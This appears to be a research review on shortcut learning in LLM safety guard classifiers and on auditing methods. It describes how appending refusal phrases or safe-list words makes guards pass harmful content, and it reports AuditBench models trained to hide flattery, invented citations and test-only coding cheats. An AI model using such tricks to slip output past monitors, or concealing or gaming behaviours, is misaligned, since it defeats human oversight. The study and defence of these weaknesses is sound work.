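In WildGuard's training data, the entries that scored highest for "safe" were all typical of questions. Tasawong and colleagues listed the top 100 words for each label. Words from the safe list made up 33.0% of the average safe prompt but 9.6% of the average harmful one. Words from the harmful list made up 16.5% of the average safe prompt and 34.4% of the average harmful one.

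### Lists of words that mean nothing

These figures describe the data, so Tasawong and colleagues also tested whether guards use the pattern. They gave the guards prompts made of 1 to 100 words drawn at random from the harmful list. These prompts contain no request, so a guard should let them through. For both guards in this test, false positives generally rose with the number of words, but not when the words were drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Words from the safe list also made the guards miss more harmful prompts.

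The word lists are good evidence that vocabulary alone can trigger a verdict, but they don't isolate the effect of grammar. The harmful list mixes ordinary function words with words about controversy and conflict, and a string of the latter may resemble a fragment of hostile text. Testing only the function words would show whether they trigger the verdict on their own.

Realistic prompts give a better idea of how much the shortcut matters. The XSTest and JailbreakBench test sets both contain harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Tasawong and colleagues report WildGuard's precision and recall on each, and we can use these to work out how many harmless prompts it flagged.

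| Test set | Words from the safe list in harmless prompts | Words from the harmful list in harmless prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 3 of 250 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 45 of 100 |

We would expect this from a guard that uses the shortcut, although the two sets also differ in topic and difficulty. But the harmful prompts in XSTest are also full of words from the safe list (36.2%), and WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them. Question words evidently push the verdict towards "safe" but don't usually determine it.

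### Subtracting the effect of shuffled text

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to correct WildGuard's verdicts without retraining it. Shuffling the words of a prompt destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, so the guard's output on the shuffled version estimates how much the words contribute by themselves. The correction subtracts part of that output:

corrected logit = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

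f is the guard's logit, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ is a weight based on the share of the prompt's words that are on the list. For example, take α = 1, λ = 0.3 and three prompts whose shuffled versions all have a logit gap of 1.5:

| Prompt | Original gap | Corrected gap | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless command | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Plainly harmful command | 4.0 | 3.55 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
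| Harmful command that the guard barely catches | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the correction lets the harmless command through but also misses the third prompt.

The real results show the same trade-off. Correcting for harmful-list words at full strength raised mean precision across six test sets from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered mean recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. At those rates, on a test set with 1,000 harmful prompts, the corrected guard would flag about 130 fewer harmless prompts and miss 73 more harmful ones. Correcting for safe-list words instead raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%.

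One reason for the trade-off is that shuffling keeps every word, including legitimate evidence. A request for help with a bomb still contains "bomb" after shuffling, so the correction subtracts some evidence the guard should use. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that reducing the influence of shortcuts does not enable a guard to recognize intent, and they recommend changing the training instead.

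Schuster and colleagues had tried that for fact-checking by giving more weight to training examples in which a telltale phrase appeared with an unusual label. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on a test set where the claim alone didn't help predict the label, but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on the ordinary test set. The gain was small, but the method didn't require any new examples.

### Blunt wording as evidence of harm

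In a later study, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) changed both the training data and a guard's hidden states. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions that had the same intent but differed in bluntness. All four guards flagged more of the blunter versions.

Part of this response is reasonable, since a prompt that states a harmful aim outright is clearer evidence than one that implies it. To test whether wording alone also has an effect, Karne averaged the change in one guard's hidden states between the least blunt and the bluntest versions. Adding this average to the hidden states of a set of harmful prompts, without changing their text, raised the share that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. An average computed only from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so it must have captured something about wording that the guard treated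 as harm.

Karne then fine-tuned the guard on harmful requests in all three versions. On requests that the protected language model would have answered, recall rose from 24% to 98%, but the guard also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in matching versions to the training data reduced these errors but lowered recall to 89%. A more obvious remedy, adding harmless prompts from a public over-refusal test, wiped out the gains on other test sets because the guard learned a new shortcut based on wording, as also happened with the tennis question.

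An auditor who reads hidden states can run into the same problem. *The Illusion of Intent* examines linear probes that detect harmful prompts from a model's hidden states. Before the researchers removed telltale vocabulary, the probes ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Afterwards, they ranked the harmful prompt higher in fewer than 10% of harmful-harmless pairs, far worse than guessing. A probe labeled "harmful intent" may therefore mostly detect particular words.

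### Refusals that always count as harmless

Unlike Tasawong and colleagues, who studied only prompts, Feng and colleagues examined responses. They began by counting the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two training sets, WildGuardMix and the one used for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Response | Label | WildGuardMix | GuardReasoner's data |
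|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful". A guard that only detected refusals, calling them harmless and everything else harmful, would match 89% of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in the other set. Training therefore does little to teach a guard to detect harmful content in a response that contains a refusal.

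The second dataset is not independent confirmation, because *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took 86,759 of its 127,544 examples from WildGuard's training data. Most of the imbalance may come from those examples.

Most refusals are harmless, and some developers build the assumption that a refusal is safe into their software. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) trained a small guard on WildGuard's data and describes a rule that changes the verdict on a response to "safe" when a refusal is detected, though its reported results use a different rule. An auditor can find a rule like this in the documentation, but must test the guard to find a shortcut it has learned.

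### Testing whether guards use refusals

Feng and colleagues ran nine guards on harmful responses, then added a refusal phrase to each response and ran them again. The harmful content stayed the same, so the correct verdict did too. They repeated this with three phrases and computed

failure rate = (harmful responses that the guard flags at first but passes with at least one of the phrases) / (all harmful responses)

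The main test set, WildGuardTest, has 282 harmful responses. Any added text might disturb a guard, so the researchers also added three control sentences that expressed no refusal, one of which mentioned safety, and counted failures in the same way. In the seven guards that they later repaired, refusal phrases caused an average failure rate of 16.4%, compared with 4.2% for the control sentences. They also tested one guard with a fragment that shared words with the refusals but expressed no refusal, and it caused no failures. The guards seem to respond to refusal rather than to extra text, safety vocabulary or a few particular words.

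The failure rate also understates the problem because it is calculated over all harmful responses, including those the guards had already missed. The seven guards originally flagged 71.6% of the harmful responses on average, so a refusal phrase flipped roughly 23% of their correct verdicts (16.4 / 71.6).

General-purpose language models acting as safety judges have shown a similar weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 of them on pairs made up of a response and the same response with an apology added, so the correct answer was always a tie. Nine models clearly preferred the apologetic version, one preferred the original, and one nearly always answered that the two were tied. These models are now old, but the study still matters for audits because the judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily more robust. A high accuracy score therefore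 does not show that a judge ignores the cue.

### Guards trained on more varied data

Two of Feng and colleagues' nine guards were trained on Aegis2.0 or a dataset derived from it. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) report that their first version contained few refusals, so they had a language model write 5,200 more. They asked for several strategies, including direct refusals, offers of other help, explanations of the possible harm, and attempts to change the subject.

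The two guards were much less sensitive to refusal phrases. Their failure rates were at most 1.4 percentage points higher with refusal phrases than with the control sentences, whereas the gap was at least 10 points for every guard trained on WildGuardMix or GuardReasoner's data. This is consistent with imbalanced data causing the shortcut, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because Ghosh and colleagues' rule of labeling refusals "safe" means their data also links refusals to harmlessness.

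The other safe responses may explain the difference. In WildGuardMix, 82% of the unharmful responses to harmful prompts are refusals. If safe responses take many forms, a guard that relies only on refusals will misclassify more of them during training, so training is more likely to teach it to recognize harmful content. But the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, either of which could explain the result. A direct test would train the same model twice, once on WildGuardMix as it is and once with added harmful responses that contain refusals.

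### Harm verdicts and refusal verdicts

Five of the guards also classify whether a response is a refusal, so Feng and colleagues could test a simple explanation of the shortcut, that the guard first classifies the response as a refusal and then labels it harmless for that reason. If that were the whole mechanism, the refusal and harm labels should change together.

The harm and refusal verdicts changed together only some of the time. When a phrase flipped the harm verdict, it also flipped the refusal verdict in 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. This is higher than the overall rate of refusal flips, so the two are related. But in at least a third of the cases where the harm verdict flipped, the refusal verdict stayed the same.

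A refusal phrase can flip a guard's harm verdict but not its refusal verdict even if the guard uses the same mechanism for both. Suppose that r measures refusal language in a response, the guard's logit gap for harm is 0.5 − r, and the guard reports a refusal when r is above 1. A phrase that raises r from 0 to 0.8 changes the gap from 0.5 to −0.3, which flips only the harm verdict. Both verdicts depend on r but have different thresholds. Comparing the verdicts cannot rule out a shared mechanism, so Feng and colleagues intervened on the guards' components.

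### Splitting a guard into two branches

Earlier researchers removed shortcuts by switching off parts of a model. *Debiasing Masks* (2022) did this for language-understanding tasks by eliminating selected weights. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) studied film-review classifiers that rely on actors' names, traced this reliance to particular attention heads (components that move information between words), and deactivated those heads.

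Feng and colleagues masked attention heads together with neurons, which process the information at each word. Every component i adds a contribution c_i to the hidden state. The method gives each one a gate, m_i, that is either 1 or 0, and uses the gates to divide the guard into two branches:

retained branch = Σ m_i × c_i

complementary branch = Σ (1 − m_i) × c_i

Each component therefore belongs to exactly one branch. Training changes only the gates and leaves the guard's weights fixed. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the method trains a number t for each gate. The gate is 1 when σ(t) exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, where σ is the function that turns a logit into a score. When calculating gradients, the method treats the gate as if it were σ(t).

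Training minimises three terms:

loss = 10 × (errors of the retained branch) + (errors of the complementary branch) + 10 × (share of components in the complementary branch)

For most of the guards, the retained branch has to reproduce the original verdicts on 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses. The complementary branch has to reproduce the mistaken verdict, "unharmful", on about 300 harmful responses with an added refusal phrase. The last term keeps the complementary branch small. (For the GuardReasoner models, the retained branch also practises on responses with a phrase that did not mislead the guard.)

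A guard with two components illustrates why this isolates the shortcut. On a harmful response, the first component adds 3 to the logit gap for "harmful". The second subtracts 4 if the response contains a refusal phrase and otherwise adds 0.

| Components kept | Retained branch, original response | Complementary branch, response with refusal | Repaired guard, response with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
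| Both | 3 (harmful) | 0 (undecided) | −1 (unharmful) |
| First only | 3 (harmful) | −4 (unharmful) | 3 (harmful) |
| Second only | 0 (undecided) | 3 (harmful) | −4 (unharmful) |

Only the middle row meets both goals, with "harmful" in the retained branch and "unharmful" in the complementary one. After training, Feng and colleagues permanently set the complementary branch's components to 0. In the real guards, those components made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total. Finding them took up to a few hours on one graphics card, and the repaired guard runs no slower than the original.

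### Fewer failures and more flags

Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards, leaving out the two with more varied training data. They trained the gates only on WildGuardMix examples and tested the repaired guards on three datasets. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R).

| Test data | Failure rate, before and after | Recall, before and after | F1, before and after |
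|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.39% → 3.44% | 71.6% → 76.7% | 75.3% → 75.0% |
| Aegis2.0 test set | 20.35% → 4.14% | 75.6% → 82.3% | 76.7% → 79.2% |
| BeaverTails | 17.00% → 4.00% | 73.1% → 77.4% | 79.9% → 82.3% |

The failure rate fell by about four fifths on all three. On WildGuardTest, it ended slightly below the 4.2% that the control sentences had caused before the repair, so little refusal-specific effect remained on average. The failure rate also fell when the phrases were added in ways the gates had not been trained on.

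The evidence for transfer has a large gap because the researchers tested the repaired guards with the same three refusal phrases they had used to train the gates. Other phrases had also caused failures in the original guards, but the researchers do not report testing them after the repair. The results therefore show that the repair works on new responses, but leave open whether it works for other refusal phrases.

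Feng and colleagues say the repair broadly preserved normal accuracy, and F1 barely changed. But F1 can stay the same when a guard makes more errors of one kind and fewer of the other. On WildGuardTest, the reported recall and F1 imply that after the repair the average guard caught 14 more of the 282 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29 more of the 1,406 harmless ones, which raised its false positive rate from 3.7% to 5.8%. False positives rose for all seven guards, and an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless would notice the increase.

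The way the gates are trained could explain the extra flags. Every target for the complementary branch is "unharmful", so a component that pushes towards "unharmful" on any text would fit those targets as well as one that responds to refusals. Removing such components makes a guard stricter in general, and a stricter guard is harder to flip. Feng and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would show how much of the improvement comes from this general strictness. One would lower the original guard's threshold until it produces the same number of false positives, and the other would switch off an equal number of randomly chosen components.

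They compared masking different types of component in one guard. Masking only attention heads left a failure rate of 16%. Masking only neurons reduced it to 0, but recall fell from 67% to 30%. A guard that flags so little has few correct verdicts left to lose, so a low failure rate is informative only if recall holds up. Masking both types gave a failure rate of 2.9% and a recall of 72%.

### Separable components

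The repair hardly affected the guards' ability to recognise refusals. In the five guards that report refusals, the average F1 for recognising them went from 87.1% to 86.6%, while the share of harmful responses that an added phrase led them to label as refusals fell from 25.3% to 7.7%. If the guards used exactly the same components to recognise refusals and to rely on them, the repair should have damaged recognition too. Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut and genuine refusal recognition are partly separable.

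The experiment shows that developers can remove most of the shortcut's effect and keep refusal recognition, which is what they need to know. It is weaker evidence about how the original guard works. Training explicitly rewarded the gates for preserving the verdicts on genuine refusals, so it searched for a way to divide the components that would do this. Even if the removed components had contributed to recognizing refusals, redundant copies of the same information could support recognition after the repair. The researchers also did not describe what the removed components respond to. The mask identifies which components to switch off, but people cannot read it as an explanation, whereas in SHIFT they could judge each feature individually.

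Feng and colleagues also knew the shortcut before they looked inside any guard. They found the imbalance by counting labels and confirmed its effect by changing texts. The gates then needed hundreds of examples in which a refusal phrase had misled the guard. An auditor can't collect such examples for a shortcut nobody suspects, so this method can only repair known shortcuts. Finding new ones requires a search that starts from the features themselves. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) ran such a search on a detector of malicious prompts and classed 28% of the 50 most influential sparse-autoencoder features as shortcuts.

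## Can an auditor find a shortcut nobody has named?

Testing whether an auditor can discover a shortcut requires a model with a shortcut that the researchers know about and the auditor does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such models for images. They planted a signal in the training data, showed two groups of people explanations of the resulting classifiers, and told only one group what to look for. The other group did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

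### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Each classifier estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. In one version of the hand data, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every X-ray in the pre-puberty class. In other versions, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background.

To check whether a classifier had learned the tag, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes:

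shortcut score = (images that move to "pre-puberty" after adding the tag) / (images first put in another class)

A classifier counted as relying on a signal if its score for that signal was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores for all three signals were below 0.1.

The study tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of the most important pixels, concept activation vectors, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. Three measures describe what an auditor could learn from them:

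- **Known signal.** The image contains the tag and the classifier relies on it. The measure is how closely the explanation matches an ideal one that picks out only the tag.
- **Cause for concern.** The image has no tag. The measure is how similar the explanations of the shortcut classifier and a clean one are. If they are nearly identical, the auditor has nothing to notice.
- **False alarm.** The image contains the tag. The measure is again how similar the two classifiers' explanations are. High similarity means that the tag can look important even in a classifier that ignores it.

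For heatmaps, all three use a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the range across four heatmap methods on hand X-rays.

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Heatmaps did reasonably well when the shortcut was a known tag and badly when it was blur. Their false alarms are also a serious problem. On the dog pictures, the simplest heatmap matched the ideal one slightly better for a classifier that ignored the tag (0.76) than for one that relied on it (0.71).

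The cause-for-concern result is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity under the paper's rule of thumb. So the two classifiers' heatmaps did differ on ordinary X-rays. But an auditor rarely has a clean copy to compare with, and a heatmap of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag. The heatmaps of two clean classifiers trained from different random weights might also differ this much.

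The concept tests on hand X-rays covered the planted signals and six regions of the hand that radiologists examine. They detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. Scores for the six regions did not differ detectably between shortcut and clean classifiers. Similarly, an auditor who tested a guard only for "threat" and "insult" could get normal scores even if the guard relied on dialect.

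### What 200 people concluded

In the human study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, with warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, with warning |
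|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned about the possible signals and saw concept scores rejected the shortcut classifier. Without a warning, the shortcut classifier's median rating was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 with none. Heatmaps and concept scores may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. The influential training images did not raise even that doubt, because people who saw them gave the clean classifier a 3 as well.

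A rating also measures discovery only indirectly. Someone can distrust a classifier for the wrong reason, and a developer who hears only that a model seems unreliable doesn't know what to fix. A stricter test would count how many people named the planted signal.

These explanation methods are older than today's sparse autoencoders, and none gives the auditor a list of features learned from the model. The closest thing in the study is a small check of ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur. A method can only list a shortcut that it has first separated from everything else, so discovery can fail before an auditor sees anything. Sparse autoencoders separate concepts differently, so the 25% figure does not apply to them.

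### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, 2022) replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people overlook it. They replaced the human auditor with a classifier trained to predict, from a single explanation, whether the explained model relies on a planted signal. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, where 0.5 is chance.

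The task was to recognise simple shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the remaining 30 of each.

| Images | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
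| Flat shapes | 0.72–0.83 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.57–0.72 |

With the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier almost always recognised a shortcut model from its heatmaps. This held even for images that lacked the signal and came from classes the signal had never been linked to, where a person would see nothing unusual.

The result shows that a shortcut can leave traces in explanations, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had labelled as having or lacking one signal. An auditor with a single guard has no such collection, and would have to choose a shortcut to plant before building one.

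Concept extraction scored lowest in five of the six tests. Cardozo and colleagues note that its output has far fewer dimensions than a heatmap, which limits what it can express. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about how a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features would perform.

### Planted words in toxic comments

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) ran a comparable experiment on text. They inserted made-up words into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let those words determine the label. The simplest shortcut was a single word. In a second version, that word determined the label only if another made-up word was also present, and in a third, the order of two made-up words did. Real classifiers also learn shortcuts of several words. BERT, for example, can learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" in film reviews and largely ignore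 the rest of the text.

The researchers confirmed that each model used its shortcut. Models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, while models trained on the original data were at chance. They then ranked the words of each text by importance and measured how many of the planted words came out on top:

precision = (planted words among the top k) / k

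Here k is the number of words in the shortcut. The table shows results for Wikipedia comments with BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network.

| Method | Model | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × word vector | BERT | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gradient × word vector | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
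| LIME, which hides random words | BERT | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LIME, which hides random words | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. An auditor can't tell in advance which method suits a new guard, but can plant a known shortcut in a copy of the guard and see which method finds it.

The near-perfect scores for BERT do not show that people would easily find unknown shortcuts, because every test text contained the shortcut and the study had no human auditors. In a real audit, most texts would not contain the shortcut, and the auditor would have to notice that the same word kept appearing among the highlights. A dialect would be even harder to notice, because its markers vary from text to text. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

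### An argument for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders could help with this because they gather many texts under one feature and describe what the texts share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that discovery is what these tools are best at. Their argument has five premises:

1. Sparse autoencoders do worse than simple methods at detecting a concept in text and at steering a language model towards it.
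2. In both of those tasks, the researcher names the concept in advance.
3. In discovery, the concept is the answer, and simple methods are poorly equipped to list candidates.
4. Mistaken candidates do little damage, because researchers can check each one afterwards without the autoencoder.
5. Discovery projects have already produced good results.

They conclude that the poor results on known concepts should not put researchers off using sparse autoencoders to find unknown ones.

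The first premise has strong support. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained ordinary probes on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, and other probes on up to 128 sparse-autoencoder features. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would. Including the autoencoder probes among the candidates slightly lowered average performance on new data. The autoencoder probes also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts.

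*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts, using sets of 500 named concepts. Subtracting average hidden states was among the best methods for detection. The same technique gives a dialect direction from matched pairs. Prompting the model worked best for steering, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. An auditor who already suspects dialect should therefore start with matched pairs instead of searching a sparse autoencoder for a dialect feature.

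Later work narrowed the gap in steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and named features using posts that people had tagged by topic, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting.

This improvement suggests that poorly chosen or poorly described features caused part of the earlier failure. But an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no labelled examples of it and must rely on automatic feature descriptions, which can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If a guard relied on a feature like this, an auditor who read only the description would suspect the wrong shortcut.

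### When a simple probe finds the same shortcut

The second and third premises leave out some of the evidence, because Kantamneni and colleagues also tried discovery. In one of their datasets, a single feature separated human texts from ChatGPT's fairly well, giving the correct text the higher score 82% of the time, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers checked the last character of each text and found a shortcut nobody had named before: ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space.

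An ordinary probe, a logistic regression trained on the dataset, led to the same discovery. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million words and word fragments of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. An auditor could similarly run a guard on a large collection of harmless text and read the passages with the highest scores, which requires only the guard's outputs.

Sparse autoencoders may still have an advantage when a guard has several shortcuts. A probe combines everything that predicts the label into one direction, so a strong cue can hide a weaker one. An autoencoder can show both as separate features. The punctuation example can't test this because it involved only one conspicuous cue.

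More encouraging evidence comes from another of their datasets, in which sentences are labelled as grammatical or not. Both a sparse-autoencoder feature and an ordinary probe flagged sentences with wrong labels. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a vote among three language models contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe. A feature learned without labels may be less affected by annotators' mistakes, which matters for guards because such mistakes contribute to dialect bias.

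A fair comparison should also include a method like UNMASK, which lists candidate shortcuts from the texts alone rather than from sparse autoencoder features.

### What checking can catch

The fourth premise is right about false discoveries. If a feature's description suggests that a guard penalises a dialect, the auditor can collect new matched pairs and compare the guard's scores on them. A wrong description will fail this test.

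An auditor who tests a list of 20 candidate shortcuts and rejects them all has learned only about those 20. The classifier may still rely on a shortcut that isn't on the list. An auditor can measure how often a method misses shortcuts only by testing it on models with planted ones.

### Whether earlier discoveries cover biased classifiers

Peng and colleagues cite several projects in support of the fifth premise. In one, researchers looked for concepts that predict how much engagement a news headline gets, and found protests and "how to" questions, among others. They trained an autoencoder on the headlines' vector representations, selected features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, short phrases or prompting a language model, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The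 researchers also used it on congressional speeches and found concepts that predict a speaker's party, such as tax cuts for the wealthy.

These projects explain labels in a dataset, which corresponds to the first stage of an audit, finding cues associated with a verdict. UNMASK's film-review test showed that a classifier may not rely on such cues. An auditor could adapt the headline method to a guard by using the guard's own verdicts as labels instead of engagement, then ablating each selected feature to test whether the guard relies on it.

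A project closer to moderation studied human preference data and found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A reward model trained on such choices might learn the same preferences, but finding them in the data does not prove that a model learned them.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines which internal features a model uses. In one case, a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote a line of verse ending in that word, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. This is good evidence of a mechanism in a chosen example, but it doesn't measure how often the method would find a bias in a classifier.

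None of these results therefore tests whether an auditor can use internal features to find an unnamed shortcut in a guard classifier. Peng and colleagues list auditing and spurious correlations among future uses, which fits the evidence they cite. Rajiv Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors, also led the headline and preference projects, so independent replications would be useful.

### Auditing agents with a list of features

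In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to a blinded test by using AI agents as auditors. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model for each set of tools.

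The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without needing access to hidden states. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.

Sparse-autoencoder features did help in one case, where some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one version of these models, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the features, which included ones for AI governance and criticism of government. Two tools that did not use hidden states reached 15 of 16.

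In another case, the agent missed the answer even though the features contained a clue. The model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A feature for the input and output formats of programming contests was active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A list of features is useful only if the auditor uses it to form the right hypothesis and then tests that hypothesis.

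The design of Sheshadri and colleagues' tool may also explain some of the poor result. The tool extracted features from 50 fixed, general prompts and ranked the features by how active they were, not by their effect on the model's answers. A language model then removed features it classified as low-level or syntactic. If a guard has a dialect shortcut, this filter could discard the features the auditor needs, such as those for double negatives or habitual "be".

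The hidden behaviours differ from a guard's shortcuts in other ways:

| | AuditBench models | Guard with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Training aimed at one behaviour | A by-product of skewed labels |
| Concealment | Trained not to confess | No attempt to conceal |
| What the auditor seeks | What the model tends to do | Which part of the input changes the verdict |
| What the auditor can observe | Long conversations | A label or score |

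Models trained to have one hidden behaviour may be easier to audit than guards, because that training may leave unusually clear traces in their hidden states. But a guard doesn't resist investigation, and an auditor can easily test thousands of texts on it. The hidden behaviour most like an identity shortcut was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that read hidden states helped to find it, but a tool that made the model write users' messages revealed it in 15 of 16 audits on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

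Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, and wrong guesses were not penalised. The success rates therefore do not show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### A blinded test for guards

A test for guards could combine the best parts of these studies. Researchers would train several guards from the same open model on the same texts, changing only some of the labels. One set of labels would mark a share of harmless texts in a particular dialect as unsafe, another would do the same for harmless mentions of an identity group, and a third would keep the original labels. Mixing the altered labels into normal training would imitate biased annotation better than a short extra round of training on the shortcut.

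Auditors who know the literature would test African American English and the word "gay" first, so finding those shortcuts would be little evidence that a tool can discover unknown ones. Some guards should therefore have less familiar shortcuts, such as a regional dialect of British English or the name of a small religious group.

Before any audit, the researchers would confirm each shortcut with matched pairs written by people:

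shortcut score = (harmless pairs where the guard flags only the version with the cue) / (harmless pairs where it passes the version without the cue)

They should include weak shortcuts as well as strong ones. A guard with a score above 0.85, the standard for the image classifiers, would block nearly everything in a dialect, and ordinary testing might expose that quickly.

The auditors would not know which guards had shortcuts, how many did, or what kinds to expect. The researchers would assign them at random to one of three groups with equal time and computing budgets:

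| Group | Access |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | The guard's scores, a large collection of texts, and a language model that proposes cues and edits texts |
| Simple internal tools | The same, plus hidden states, probes and differences between averages |
| Sparse autoencoder | The same as the second group, plus described features ranked by their effect on the score, with the option to ablate them |

The output-only group needs strong tools, because the best results in AuditBench came from methods that did not read hidden states. The middle group makes it possible to measure the benefit of access to hidden states separately from the benefit of the autoencoder.

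For each guard, an auditor would name up to three cues or report that there are none. Judges who don't know the auditor's group would then calculate two rates:

discovery rate = (shortcut guards whose planted cue the auditor names) / (all shortcut guards)

false alarm rate = (clean guards for which the auditor names a cue that matched pairs do not confirm) / (all clean guards)

The second rate requires the matched-pair check because a guard trained on the original labels can still have learned a real shortcut that nobody planted, and an auditor who finds one deserves credit.

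The test would need more audits than a typical pilot study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between discovery rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent audits per group is roughly

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. If an autoencoder raised discovery from 30% to 60%, 42 audits per group would be enough. An increase from 30% to 45% would take about 163. Several audits by the same person or of the same guard are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

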